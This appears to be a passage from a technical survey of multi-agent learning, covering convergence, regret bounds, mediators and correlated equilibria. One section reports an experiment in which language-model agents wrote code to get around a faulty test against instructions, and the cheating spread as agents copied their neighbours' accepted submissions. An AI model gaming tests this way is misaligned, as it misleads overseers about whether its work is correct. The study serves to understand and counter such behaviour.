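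Chaos is rare when payoffs are positively correlated. Sanders and colleagues found that agents with long memories and strongly aligned interests instead settle at one of many fixed points, depending on where they start. This happens in a wider range of settings as the number of agents grows. It poses a different problem for a cooperation scheme, because the group may settle on a poor outcome and stay there. This evidence comes entirely from simulation, because the calculation of the boundary fails for positive Γ.

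The simulations were small because a game of ten agents with ten actions each needs a hundred billion random payoffs. The largest had two agents with 50 actions, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. The researchers ran each setting from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps, and counted any run that had neither settled nor begun to repeat as chaotic. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a few of the runs counted as chaotic might have settled later. With five agents, the formula predicted somewhat more instability than the simulations showed, probably because it assumes a very large number of actions and each agent had only four. Nobody has simulated the hundred-agent case, and real games are seldom random.

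Other learning rules can also fail to settle. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if agents learn without using one another's payoff functions.

### When agents interact only with their neighbours

In the random games, every agent's payoff depends on what everyone does. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, studied games in which each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each of its neighbours in a network and receives the sum of the payoffs. Their agents use a form of Q-learning with an exploration rate τ, which is the same quantity as α/β without the scaling. They proved that, in a continuous-time version of the learning rule, play converges to a single fixed point if every agent k satisfies

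$$\tau_k>\delta_k d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the number of its neighbours and $\delta_k$ is the most that one neighbour can change its payoff from any action. N doesn't appear. A ring of a thousand agents needs no more exploration than a ring of ten, because each agent still has two neighbours.

If every link carries the same two-agent game, a sharper condition applies: τ must exceed ½σλ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents are linked, and σ measures how far linked agents' interests coincide. In the Shapley game, a three-action game on which some learning rules cycle forever, σ is 2, so the exploration rate that guarantees convergence is λ:

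| Agents | Ring | Star (one hub linked to all others) | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 100 | 2 | 9.9 | 99 |

These are sufficient conditions, so play may also settle with less exploration. But in simulations by Hussain and colleagues, the smallest exploration rate at which agents settled followed the same pattern. As the number of agents increased, it stayed flat for rings and grew linearly when everyone was linked. If each pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough. The condition is hardest to meet when linked agents want the same thing. This is expected because the condition guarantees a single fixed point, and such agents can often settle on several.

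In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) proved similar results for random networks, including networks made of communities with few links between them. In their simulations, 200 agents settled when each had few neighbours. They contrast this with the failures to settle that Sanders and colleagues found with five agents, though the games differ in more than the number of links. Designers can sometimes choose the network, for instance by limiting the communication range of robots in a swarm.

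To maintain this stability, agents must keep choosing inferior actions some of the time. The fixed point is therefore only an approximate Nash equilibrium, and an agent could gain up to an amount of order τ log A by deviating. Hussain and colleagues reduce this loss with a central procedure that repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of whichever agent has most to gain, and stops when play no longer settles. The procedure brought agents closer to equilibrium in 500 random games on rings of 15 agents. However, the fixed point need not be cooperative, even when agents converge to a single one. Some dilemmas also can't be divided up in this way, such as the public goods game, where every contribution reaches every agent.

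### Average play and current play

No-regret learners keep their guarantee even if play never settles. Suppose two drivers in the game of chicken take turns going straight while the other swerves. Each earns 7 and 2 in alternate rounds, averaging 4.5. Always swerving would have earned 4 and always going straight 3.5, so neither driver has any regret. The average of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although their strategies change every round.

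This average is hard to use without coordination. If each driver matched its own average by independently going straight half the time, they would crash in a quarter of all rounds and earn 3.75 each. Either driver could then get 4 by always swerving. Soleymani and Piliouras explain that averaging over rounds can produce correlated play even when agents randomize independently within each round. To reproduce that correlation, the agents need something that picks the same past round for all of them, such as V-learning's shared random seed or a mediator. Another option is to pay the agents so that their current play approaches an equilibrium.

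Average play can also match the equilibrium while everyone does worse than in equilibrium. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved this for an infinitely large population choosing between two options, such as drivers choosing between two roads. Each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, and drivers learn by multiplicative weights, some faster than others. In equilibrium, a fraction b takes the first road, both roads take equally long, and total travel time is as low as possible. The population settles there if all drivers learn slowly enough, but behaves chaotically if they all learn fast enough and b isn't exactly one half.

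How strongly drivers react depends on total traffic as well as on their learning rates. Doubling the traffic on the same two roads doubles the differences in travel time that drivers respond to, so a population that used to settle can become chaotic just by growing.

Even then, the average share of traffic on the first road converges to b, and the average costs of the two roads become equal. But total cost rises with the square of each road's traffic, so swings increase it. Measured in units where the whole population is 1, total cost is b(1 − b) plus the square of the distance from equilibrium. Suppose b = 0.3 and the share alternates between 0.1 and 0.5. The average share is still 0.3, but total cost is always 0.25 instead of 0.21, which is 19% higher. A planner who looked only at average traffic would miss this increase. Bielawski and colleagues also note that these drivers can have large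 regret because their learning rates never fall, so the guarantee for no-regret learners doesn't cover them.

### How regret grows with the number of agents

The lower each agent's regret, the sooner average play comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. A series of results from 2026 shows that the learning rule strongly affects how regret grows with N.

Optimistic Hedge is a variant of multiplicative weights that counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round. This works well if the other agents change slowly. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proved that if all agents use it with a suitable fixed learning rate, no agent's regret exceeds some constant, however long they play. The proof doesn't show how large the constant is.

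*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) proves that regret is at most of order A log A for two agents. For three or more agents with enough actions, the paper constructs games in which some agent's regret is exponential in N·A, whatever small fixed learning rate the agents share. Unless that rate is exponentially small, regret in some games keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, and average play stays away from equilibrium.

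Counting the latest payoffs twice helps when payoffs cycle slowly, but if a full cycle takes fewer than six rounds, the resulting forecast is out of step with the payoffs and regret rises. In the constructed games, two agents fall into a four-round cycle, and a third agent forecasts its payoffs badly as a result. Agents with a small learning rate can produce only slow cycles by themselves, so the games speed them up through a chain of blocks of actions, each cycling twice as fast as the one before. With only two agents, each agent's payoffs change only when the other's strategy does, and this feedback keeps forecast errors under control, but adding a third agent breaks the feedback.

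Agents can avoid this problem if they know in advance how many rounds T they will play. They can then choose a learning rate of order $1/(\sqrt N\log T)$, and Dagan and colleagues prove that this keeps regret at most of order √N log A log T. In *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, Ha and Luo (2026) instead let each agent adjust its own rate. An agent lowers its rate when it is doing much better than its best fixed action would have, which keeps it from disturbing the others. No agent's regret then exceeds 5120√N log A, for any number of rounds.

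Other rules change how agents forecast. ECHO-OFTRL, the algorithm in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, uses payoffs from further back as the number of agents grows. Taking differences of past payoffs, then differences of those differences, and so on N times for N agents would also do this, but if payoffs alternate between 1 and −1, each step doubles the size of the swings, so ten agents would magnify them 1,024 times. ECHO-OFTRL instead uses differences based on moving averages, which keeps the magnification below e, about 2.7, for any N. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) introduces HOOD, which follows a similar idea and has a much smaller bound.

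| Learning rule | Bound on each agent's regret, up to a constant | Increase from 10 to 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Hedge, rate chosen for T rounds (Dagan and colleagues) | √N log A log T | 3.2 times |
| ECHO-OFTRL (*Constant Individual Regret in General Games*) | N²¹ log⁴ A | about 10²¹ times |
| HOOD (Abbadi and colleagues) | N³ log² A | 1,000 times |
| Multiplicative optimism (Soleymani and Piliouras) | √N log A | 3.2 times |
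| Adaptive Optimistic Hedge (Ha and Luo) | √N log A | 3.2 times |

The exponential growth therefore comes from one way of tuning one rule, and agents can avoid it. The constants still matter, because for three agents with two actions each, Ha and Luo's bound guarantees average play within 0.01 of equilibrium only after about 615,000 rounds, nearly fourteen times as many as Soleymani and Piliouras's bound requires. All these bounds also assume that every agent uses the same rule and sees its exact expected payoffs. When the others behave arbitrarily, the best available guarantee is that an agent's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

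### How cheating spread among AI agents

Agents built on language models often work in groups without being trained between interactions, so the theorems above don't describe them directly. Their behaviour can still change as they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how reward hacking spreads this way. The study provides evidence about groups far larger than those in the simulations of random games, although it didn't test a cooperation scheme and its agents had no conflicting payoffs to reconcile.

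Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

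On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated three rounds later. On a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit didn't become permanent.

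Group size alone had little effect on cheating. When agents had no earlier submissions to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. The submissions agents saw mattered much more. In separate experiments with one model, GPT-4.1, adding a single cheat marked as accepted to the team's record raised cheating from 9% to 86%. This is stronger causal evidence than the difference between neighbours in the networks, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

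The network experiments fit the idea that local connections can matter more than N, but they don't test it, since every agent had six neighbours. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when they were clustered (34% against 26%), though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. All the network agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested only outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

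Third-party checking gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

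## How a mediator works, and how its task grows with the group

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment could reject an agent's work but couldn't act in the agent's place. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies a mediator that can. Each agent can either let the mediator choose its action, which Ivanov and colleagues call committing, or act independently. The mediator then acts for the coalition of agents that have committed, following a strategy it announced beforehand.

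Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives a prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. The mediator promises to cooperate for both agents if both commit, and to defect for an agent that commits alone. One agent's payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Other defects | Other cooperates | Other commits |
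|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Commit | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Committing never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 more if the other agent also commits. The original payoffs haven't changed, and no one has made any payments.

In general, a mediator consists of one joint strategy for every possible coalition. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, write this as a probability distribution $\psi_C$ over the joint actions of each coalition C. The result is a mediated equilibrium if no agent gains by being the only one to withdraw:

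$$u_i(\psi_{\text{all}})\ \ge\ \max_y\, u_i(y,\psi_{-i})\qquad\text{for every agent } i$$

Here $\psi_{\text{all}}$ is the strategy for the full group and $\psi_{-i}$ is the strategy for everyone except agent i. If $\psi_{-i}$ were $\psi_{\text{all}}$ with agent i's part removed, this would be the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the mediator can also change what the others do when agent i leaves. This threat lets the mediator sustain contributions in the public goods game, which a mediator that only recommends actions cannot do.

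### How many coalitions matter

A group of N agents has 2^N − 1 possible coalitions. Writing out a whole mediator takes one probability for every joint action of every coalition, or (1 + A)^N − 1 numbers:

| Agents | Coalitions | Probabilities, with 2 actions each | Coalitions in the equilibrium condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 26 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 59,048 | 11 |
| 25 | 33,554,431 | about 847 billion | 26 |
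| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 206 trillion | 31 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because the condition above involves only the full group and the N coalitions missing one agent. How the mediator would act for any other coalition does not affect whether universal commitment is an equilibrium.

Each of those N threats can still be hard to compute. To find the harshest threat against agent i, the mediator must choose the joint strategy of the other N − 1 agents that minimises what agent i can earn. This requires solving a linear program with A^(N−1) unknowns, about 537 million for thirty agents with two actions each.

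A milder threat is often enough. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator that uses two action profiles: a Nash equilibrium and a profile that gives every agent more than that equilibrium does. The mediator plays the better profile if everyone commits, and otherwise plays each committed agent's part of the equilibrium. An agent that withdraws alone then earns at most its Nash payoff, so it prefers to stay. This works for any number of agents, and the mediator has to store only the two profiles. It must find them first, however, and finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard. In the public goods game both are obvious, since everyone contributes in the better profile and nobody does in the Nash equilibrium.

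### What a mediator can achieve

In a symmetric game, agents have the same actions and swapping two agents' roles just swaps their payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every such game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible social welfare. For withdrawals by single agents, a short argument shows why:

1. If everyone commits, the mediator takes a profile with the highest welfare and assigns its roles at random. Each agent then expects 1/N of that welfare.
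2. If one agent withdraws, the mediator has the others play a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all agents use the same strategy. Every finite symmetric game has one.
3. The agent that withdrew can earn at most its payoff in that equilibrium. All agents earn the same there, so this is 1/N of the equilibrium's welfare, which can't exceed 1/N of the highest possible welfare.

Davis and colleagues give an example in which the gain from a mediator grows with the number of agents. Each of N agents sends a job to one of two machines. Using the slow machine always costs an agent slightly more than 1. Using the fast machine costs nothing unless all N agents use it, in which case it costs each of them 1. The fast machine costs less whatever the others do, so every agent uses it and the total cost is N. A mediator can instead send one randomly chosen agent to the slow machine and the rest to the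 fast one, for a total cost of just over 1. If an agent withdraws, the mediator sends all the others to the fast machine, so the agent that withdrew incurs a cost of at least 1 on either machine. With thirty agents, the mediator reduces the total cost from 30 to about 1.

There is no such guarantee when agents differ. Davis and colleagues also studied jobs of different sizes on machines whose delay is proportional to their load. With two agents, the total delay in the best mediated equilibrium can be 1.21 times the optimum. If the total weights each job's delay by its size, the ratio stays below 2.62 for any number of agents. If it weights all jobs equally, the ratio can grow without limit as agents are added, even with only two machines. More computation wouldn't help, because no mediator that all agents would agree to use can do better.

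### When agents withdraw together

Two agents may gain by withdrawing together even if neither would gain by withdrawing alone. A strong mediated equilibrium rules this out by requiring that no group of any size can make all its members better off by switching to another joint strategy. This condition must hold for all 2^N − 1 possible groups of N agents, and each group has many joint actions to choose from. Ivanov and colleagues cite this exponential growth as their reason for leaving the strong version to future work.

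A strong mediated equilibrium may also fail to exist. Suppose any two agents who team up receive 3 units to split as they like. With three agents, only one pair can form, so the payoffs add up to at most 3 and the two agents with the lowest payoffs have at most 2 between them. Those two can both gain by teaming up, whatever the mediator does for the third. With four agents, the mediator can form two pairs and give everyone 1.5, and no pair can improve on that.

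Tennenholtz reports that a symmetric game with N agents has a welfare-maximising equilibrium that resists joint deviations by any group of up to k agents if k! divides N. Otherwise, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the rule covers groups of up to five. With thirty agents, it covers groups of up to three. To cover groups of ten, N would have to be a multiple of 10!, or 3,628,800.

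A mediator can provide full protection in what Tennenholtz calls balanced symmetric games. Roughly, these are games in which the total payoff can be divided so that no group could secure more on its own. In the public goods game, for example, suppose the mediator contributes for everyone if all N agents commit, and otherwise contributes for nobody. Full contribution earns each agent r − 1. A group of s agents that withdraws can earn at most rs/N − 1 each on average, or nothing if that is negative. Neither exceeds r − 1, so no group can make all its members better off, and there is no need to check each of the 2^N − 1 possible groups separately.

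What a mediator can achieve also depends on the information it has. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with access to different information and found that a natural class of them can support fair and efficient outcomes even when agents can deviate as a group.

### Training a mediator

In these results someone has already worked out the mediator's strategy. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained a mediator by reinforcement learning while the agents were also learning. One round works as follows:

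1. Each agent has its own policy network and critic, which learn only from its own experience. Its list of actions has one extra entry, "commit".
2. The agents choose simultaneously. Those that choose to commit form the coalition C.
3. For each member, the mediator's policy network receives the member's observation, its index and the coalition, and outputs probabilities for that member's actions. The mediator draws an action for each member separately.
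4. The mediator's critic receives the coalition and all agents' observations. It estimates the future reward of every agent, including those outside the coalition.
5. The agents and the mediator update their networks. The mediator's basic goal is to maximise the total reward of the coalition's members.

Step 3 keeps the number of probabilities from growing exponentially with the group. A joint policy for thirty agents with two actions each would need about a billion probabilities, whereas separate policies need only 60. But with separate policies, the mediator can no longer correlate its members' actions. In the example with two machines, a mediator that treated thirty agents alike couldn't guarantee that exactly one went to the slow machine. The best it could do would be to send each there with probability 0.11, for an average total cost of about 4.2 instead of 1. Ivanov and colleagues mention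 coordination graphs, which model selected interactions between agents, as a way to restore some correlation.

A mediator with only the basic goal may ask for too much from some agents or give too much away to others. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. Let $V_i(C)$ be agent i's expected future reward when coalition C has formed. An agent in the coalition should do at least as well as it would outside:

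$$\mathbb E\,[V_i(C)\mid i\in C]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\,[V_i(C\setminus\{i\})\mid i\in C]$$

This is the incentive-compatibility constraint. Under the encouragement constraint, an agent outside the coalition should do at least as well by joining:

$$\mathbb E\,[V_i(C\cup\{i\})\mid i\notin C]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\,[V_i(C)\mid i\notin C]$$

Both are averages over coalitions because an agent decides whether to commit before it knows who else will. Both also require the critic to value agents inside and outside the coalition. To estimate what agent i would have earned outside, the mediator gives its critic the same situation with i removed from C.

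The mediator enforces the constraints by changing how much weight it gives each agent. When it learns how to act for member i, it maximises

$$\sum_{j\in C}V_j+\lambda_i V_i-\sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j V_j$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ rises when agent i would do better outside the coalition, so the mediator gives more weight to i's own reward. The multiplier $\mu_j$ rises when outsider j gains by staying out, so the mediator cooperates less often in ways that benefit j. There are 2N multipliers, each a single number for the whole game.

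The first constraint matters most when agents differ. In one two-agent test game, the action with the highest total reward gives the first agent 5 and the second nothing. A mediator without constraints learned to choose it, and the second agent almost never committed. With the constraints, the mediator mixed this action with mutual cooperation, both agents committed at least 98% of the time, and welfare reached 4.35, close to the constrained maximum of 4.5. The second constraint has no effect in two-agent games, because a coalition of one pursues its own member's interest and a coalition of two leaves nobody outside to free-ride. It matters with three agents, because two can cooperate while the third takes advantage.

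Agents may also have to commit for several rounds at a time, a period Ivanov and colleagues call the commitment window. A longer window makes the mediator's task easier because each agent has to benefit only on average over the window. In a two-round game, the first agent lost 1 from mutual cooperation in round one and gained 2 from it in round two. The first agent committed in round one only 1% of the time when agents could decide afresh each round, but 99% of the time when it had to decide once for both rounds.

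### The public goods game

Each of k contributors gets rk/N − 1, so a mediator that only maximises its members' welfare contributes on behalf of a coalition of k whenever k > N/r. With three agents and r = 2, it contributes for coalitions of two or three.

This mediator attracts only two agents. Once two have committed, the third gets 4/3 by staying out but would get only 1 by joining. The two members get 1/3 each, but if either left, the mediator would stop contributing for the other and both would get nothing.

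To bring in the third agent, the mediator can contribute less reliably when someone is missing. Suppose that it contributes for everyone if all N agents commit, and with probability p if exactly one stays out. An agent that commits with the rest earns r − 1. An agent that stays out and keeps its unit earns, on average, its share of N − 1 possible contributions, which is pr(N − 1)/N. Staying out brings no gain if p is at most

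$$r_{\text{out}}=\frac{N(r-1)}{r(N-1)}$$

The threshold is 0.75 for three agents with r = 2, 0.56 for ten agents with r = 2, and 0.83 for 25 agents with r = 5. As N grows, it approaches 1 − 1/r, so the threat doesn't need to become much harsher in a larger group.

The threshold only deters agents from withdrawing one at a time. With ten agents and r = 2, a mediator might contribute with probability 0.56 if one agent is missing but always contribute if two are. Two agents that withdraw together would then earn 1.6 each instead of 1. To prevent joint withdrawals, the mediator must contribute with probability at most 0.63 when two are missing, 0.71 when three are and 0.83 when four are.

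When agents are symmetric, all coalitions of the same size pose the same problem, so a mediator for 25 agents needs 25 contribution probabilities instead of a strategy for each of 33,554,431 coalitions. Ivanov and colleagues used this symmetry in the one-round game. They gave the mediator's networks only the size of the coalition, as a fraction of N, and had the mediator use the same contribution probability for every member.

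They compared the simple mediator with the constrained one in groups of 3, 10 and 25, averaging over ten training runs. Reward is again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | N = 3, r = 2 | N = 10, r = 2 | N = 25, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, simple mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Agents committing, simple mediator | 66% | 16% | 12% |
| Reward, constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Agents committing, constrained mediator | 92% | 96% | 93% |

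The constrained mediator's reward was only 0.01 lower with 25 agents than with ten. With three agents, it contributed with probability 0.774 when one agent stayed out, close to the calculated threshold of 0.75, which it was not given.

The simple mediator's result with three agents also matches the calculation, since two contributors out of three give a reward of 0.667. Its results in the larger groups are worse than free-riding alone would explain. In both groups N/r is 5, so a coalition of six is enough for the mediator to contribute, and once six have committed, no member gains by leaving. Such a coalition would earn 0.60 with ten agents and 0.24 with 25. The agents probably failed to form it because an agent gains from committing only if exactly five others have committed, and the gain is then 0.2. If six or more others have committed, it loses 0.8 by committing. Agents that choose independently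 can't ensure that exactly six commit, so they learn to stay out.

The step from ten agents to 25 is a limited test of growth because Ivanov and colleagues also raised r from 2 to 5, which kept the private loss from contributing at 0.8. Had r stayed at 2, the loss with 25 agents would have been 0.92, and a coalition would have needed at least thirteen members before its members gained by contributing. The game is also simple, with one round, two basic actions and identical agents.

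Two difficulties could still appear in larger groups. First, rounds in which at least one agent fails to commit become more common. If agents decide independently at the rates in the table, all ten commit together in about 67% of rounds, but all 25 do in only 18%. The mediator then acts for an incomplete coalition in most rounds, and any contributions it withholds to deter free-riders also hurt the agents that did commit. Second, the mediator has to react sharply to one missing agent. One agent's absence changes the network's input by 0.04 when N is 25, and by 0.001 when N is 1,000. With r = 2, the contribution probability would have to drop from 1 to about 0.5 over that difference. Ivanov and colleagues didn't test groups large enough to show whether a network can learn this.

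### Ten rounds

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a ten-round version in which agents can contribute half of what they own each round and keep what they earn. With three agents and r = 2, full contribution multiplies everyone's holdings by 1.5 per round, or about 58 times over the game. Rewards were:

| | New decision every round | One decision for all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 |
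| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 |

The top left figure again results from two agents committing while the third free-rides. Growth compounds, so two steady contributors out of three would produce only about 13% of the possible gain.

Compounding also explains why even the simple mediator succeeds when agents decide once for the whole game. An agent that stays out and keeps everything while the other two contribute ends with about 16 units, compared with 58 if it joins them. But in a single round, staying out always saves it a third of what it would have contributed. A long commitment window removes most of the incentive problem here, but it also stops agents from leaving if the mediator serves them badly.

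The constrained mediator did less well when agents could decide every round. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this may be because each multiplier was a single number that couldn't vary with the round or with what agents owned, or because a mediator with such a short window can't do much better.

With ten agents and r = 5, the constrained mediator reached 0.729 and the simple one 0.0. Agents committed to the constrained mediator 90% of the time, and they didn't always commit even when the window covered the whole game. In this version the mediator's policy network received the coalition itself instead of only its size, so its input could be any of 1,023 coalitions. The mediator's fairly high reward suggests that a network can generalize across many coalitions without learning each one separately. However, the agents were still identical, which makes generalizing easier, and the ten-round results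 don't cover more than ten agents.

### Mediators designed by language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could design mediators themselves. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas. Three had two players, and the fourth was a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5.

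Each agent first proposed a mediator by stating one action for each possible number of committed agents. In the three-player game, a good proposal is to keep the money if one or two agents commit and to contribute if all three do. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent decided whether to commit to the winning mediator or act for itself.

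In a separate condition, the agents proposed and voted on contracts, which attach a payment to each action and take effect only if everyone signs. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times. On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| | No scheme | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (2 players) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
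| Traveller's dilemma (2 players) | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game (2 players) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game (3 players) | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Mediators did worst in the only game with three players. This fits the argument that free-riding on a coalition first becomes possible with three agents, but it is weak evidence about group size because the games differ in other ways and contracts did best in that game. The quality of the proposals explains part of the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposed mediators made universal commitment a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model in each game often proposed mediators that didn't work.

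GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B also often refused good offers by failing to commit to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Under mediation, this population reached full cooperation in all four games, including the one with three players. Without any scheme, the same selection for self-interest reduced what little cooperation there was.

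Tewolde and colleagues didn't test groups of more than three. Their procedure would remain manageable for somewhat larger groups, since each of N agents has to read N proposals with N entries each, or 900 entries for thirty agents. But this assumes that the mediator treats all committed agents alike. If agents had different roles and the mediator's response depended on exactly who had committed, each proposal could need up to 2^N − 1 entries, or about a billion for thirty agents. Testing would become computationally demanding at smaller group sizes, because six models can fill two seats in 36 ways and three seats in 216, but ten seats in about 60 million. In a symmetric game the order of the seats doesn't matter, which reduces the last figure to 3,003.

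## The cost of finding a good equilibrium to recommend

A mediator that can only recommend actions chooses the distribution from which it draws action profiles, and it cannot threaten to act differently when an agent disobeys. To raise welfare, as it can in the game of chicken, it must find a correlated equilibrium that is better than the outcome the agents would reach without it.

### The linear program

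Write σ(a) for the probability of recommending profile a, and w(a) for the social welfare of that profile. The best correlated equilibrium solves

$$\max_\sigma \sum_a \sigma(a)\,w(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z \sigma(x,z)\,[\,u_i(x,z)-u_i(y,z)\,]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every agent i and every pair of different actions x and y. As before, z ranges over the other agents' joint actions. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to 1. There are A^N unknown probabilities but only N·A(A − 1) incentive constraints. With two actions per agent, that gives:

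| Agents | Unknown probabilities | Incentive constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 60 |

A faster linear programming algorithm would not help, because the program itself is exponentially large and merely reading it takes exponential time.

There is always a best equilibrium that uses no more profiles than the program has constraints, including the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Thirty agents with two actions each therefore need at most 61 profiles. The mediator can easily check a proposed list of 61 by looking up at most 3,660 payoffs, but finding the right 61 among a billion profiles is difficult.

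The mediator may be able to achieve more if agents must decide whether to follow it before they see its recommendation. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, give this two-agent example, where k is any number above 1 and the row agent's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 0 | −k², 0 | −k², 1 |
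| Bottom | −k², 0 | 1, 0 | −k², −1 |

Suppose the mediator recommends Top and Left half the time, and Bottom and Middle the other half. Average welfare is (k + 1)/2. If the column agent were told to play Left, it would know that the row agent was playing Top, and would switch to Right to earn 1. But if it had to commit to Right in advance, it would earn 1 or lose 1 equally often, so it would gain nothing. The scheme is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. At k = 99, its average welfare is 50, while the best correlated equilibrium has a welfare of 1. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide when each agent has only two actions.

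### Finding some equilibrium

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives a polynomial-time method for finding some correlated equilibrium in nine classes of succinct games. The method works on the dual of the linear program, a second program in which unknowns and constraints trade places. For thirty agents with two actions each, the dual has 60 unknowns and about a billion constraints. Each unknown can be read as an agent's tendency to switch from one action to another.

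A solution to the dual would prove that the game has no correlated equilibrium. Every game has one, so the dual has no solution. The algorithm looks for one anyway, which is why Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call it "ellipsoid against hope":

1. The algorithm keeps a region that would have to contain any solution, and tests the region's centre, which is a list of switching tendencies.
2. It works out how often each agent would play each action in the long run if it kept switching at those rates. If all agents independently play these long-run mixtures, their gains from obeying, weighted by the tendencies, add up to exactly zero. In a solution they would have to add up to −1 or less, so the centre is not a solution.
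3. The algorithm cuts away the part of the region that contains the centre, and repeats.
4. After polynomially many cuts, the region is too small to contain a solution. By then the algorithm has collected a polynomial number of independent mixtures, and a small linear program finds weights that combine them into a correlated equilibrium.

To do this, the algorithm needs each agent's expected payoff when everyone randomizes independently. Summing over a billion profiles would take too long, but in succinct games the expected payoff can usually be computed faster. In the public goods game, it depends only on the sum of the contribution probabilities. In a congestion game, where the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it, the algorithm can add the drivers one at a time and update the probability of each possible total.

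Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) that the original algorithm could fail to find an exact equilibrium, though a small change let it find approximate ones efficiently. Jiang and Leyton-Brown restored the exact result in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) by making each cut with a single action profile. Their version also returns a short list of profiles, which is easier for a mediator to use.

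### Why the best equilibrium is harder to find

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also proved that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard in eight of their nine classes. The exception is symmetric games, where payoffs depend only on how many agents choose each action. With thirty agents and two actions, there are 31 possible counts instead of about a billion action profiles.

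One of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's proofs uses the satisfiability problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They turn each variable into an agent that chooses true or false and always earns 0. Each clause becomes an agent that picks one of its three variables and earns 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause.

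It is easy to find an equilibrium of this game. The variable agents can choose any values, and each clause agent picks a variable that satisfies its clause, if there is one. But a mediator that found the best equilibrium would also solve the satisfiability problem, because every clause agent earns 1 in that equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, identify the step that becomes hard. To maximise welfare with the ellipsoid method, the algorithm must repeatedly look for a profile a with a high value of

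$$\hat w(a)=\sum_i\Big[\,u_i(a)+\sum_{y}p_i(a_i,y)\,\big(u_i(a)-u_i(y,a_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

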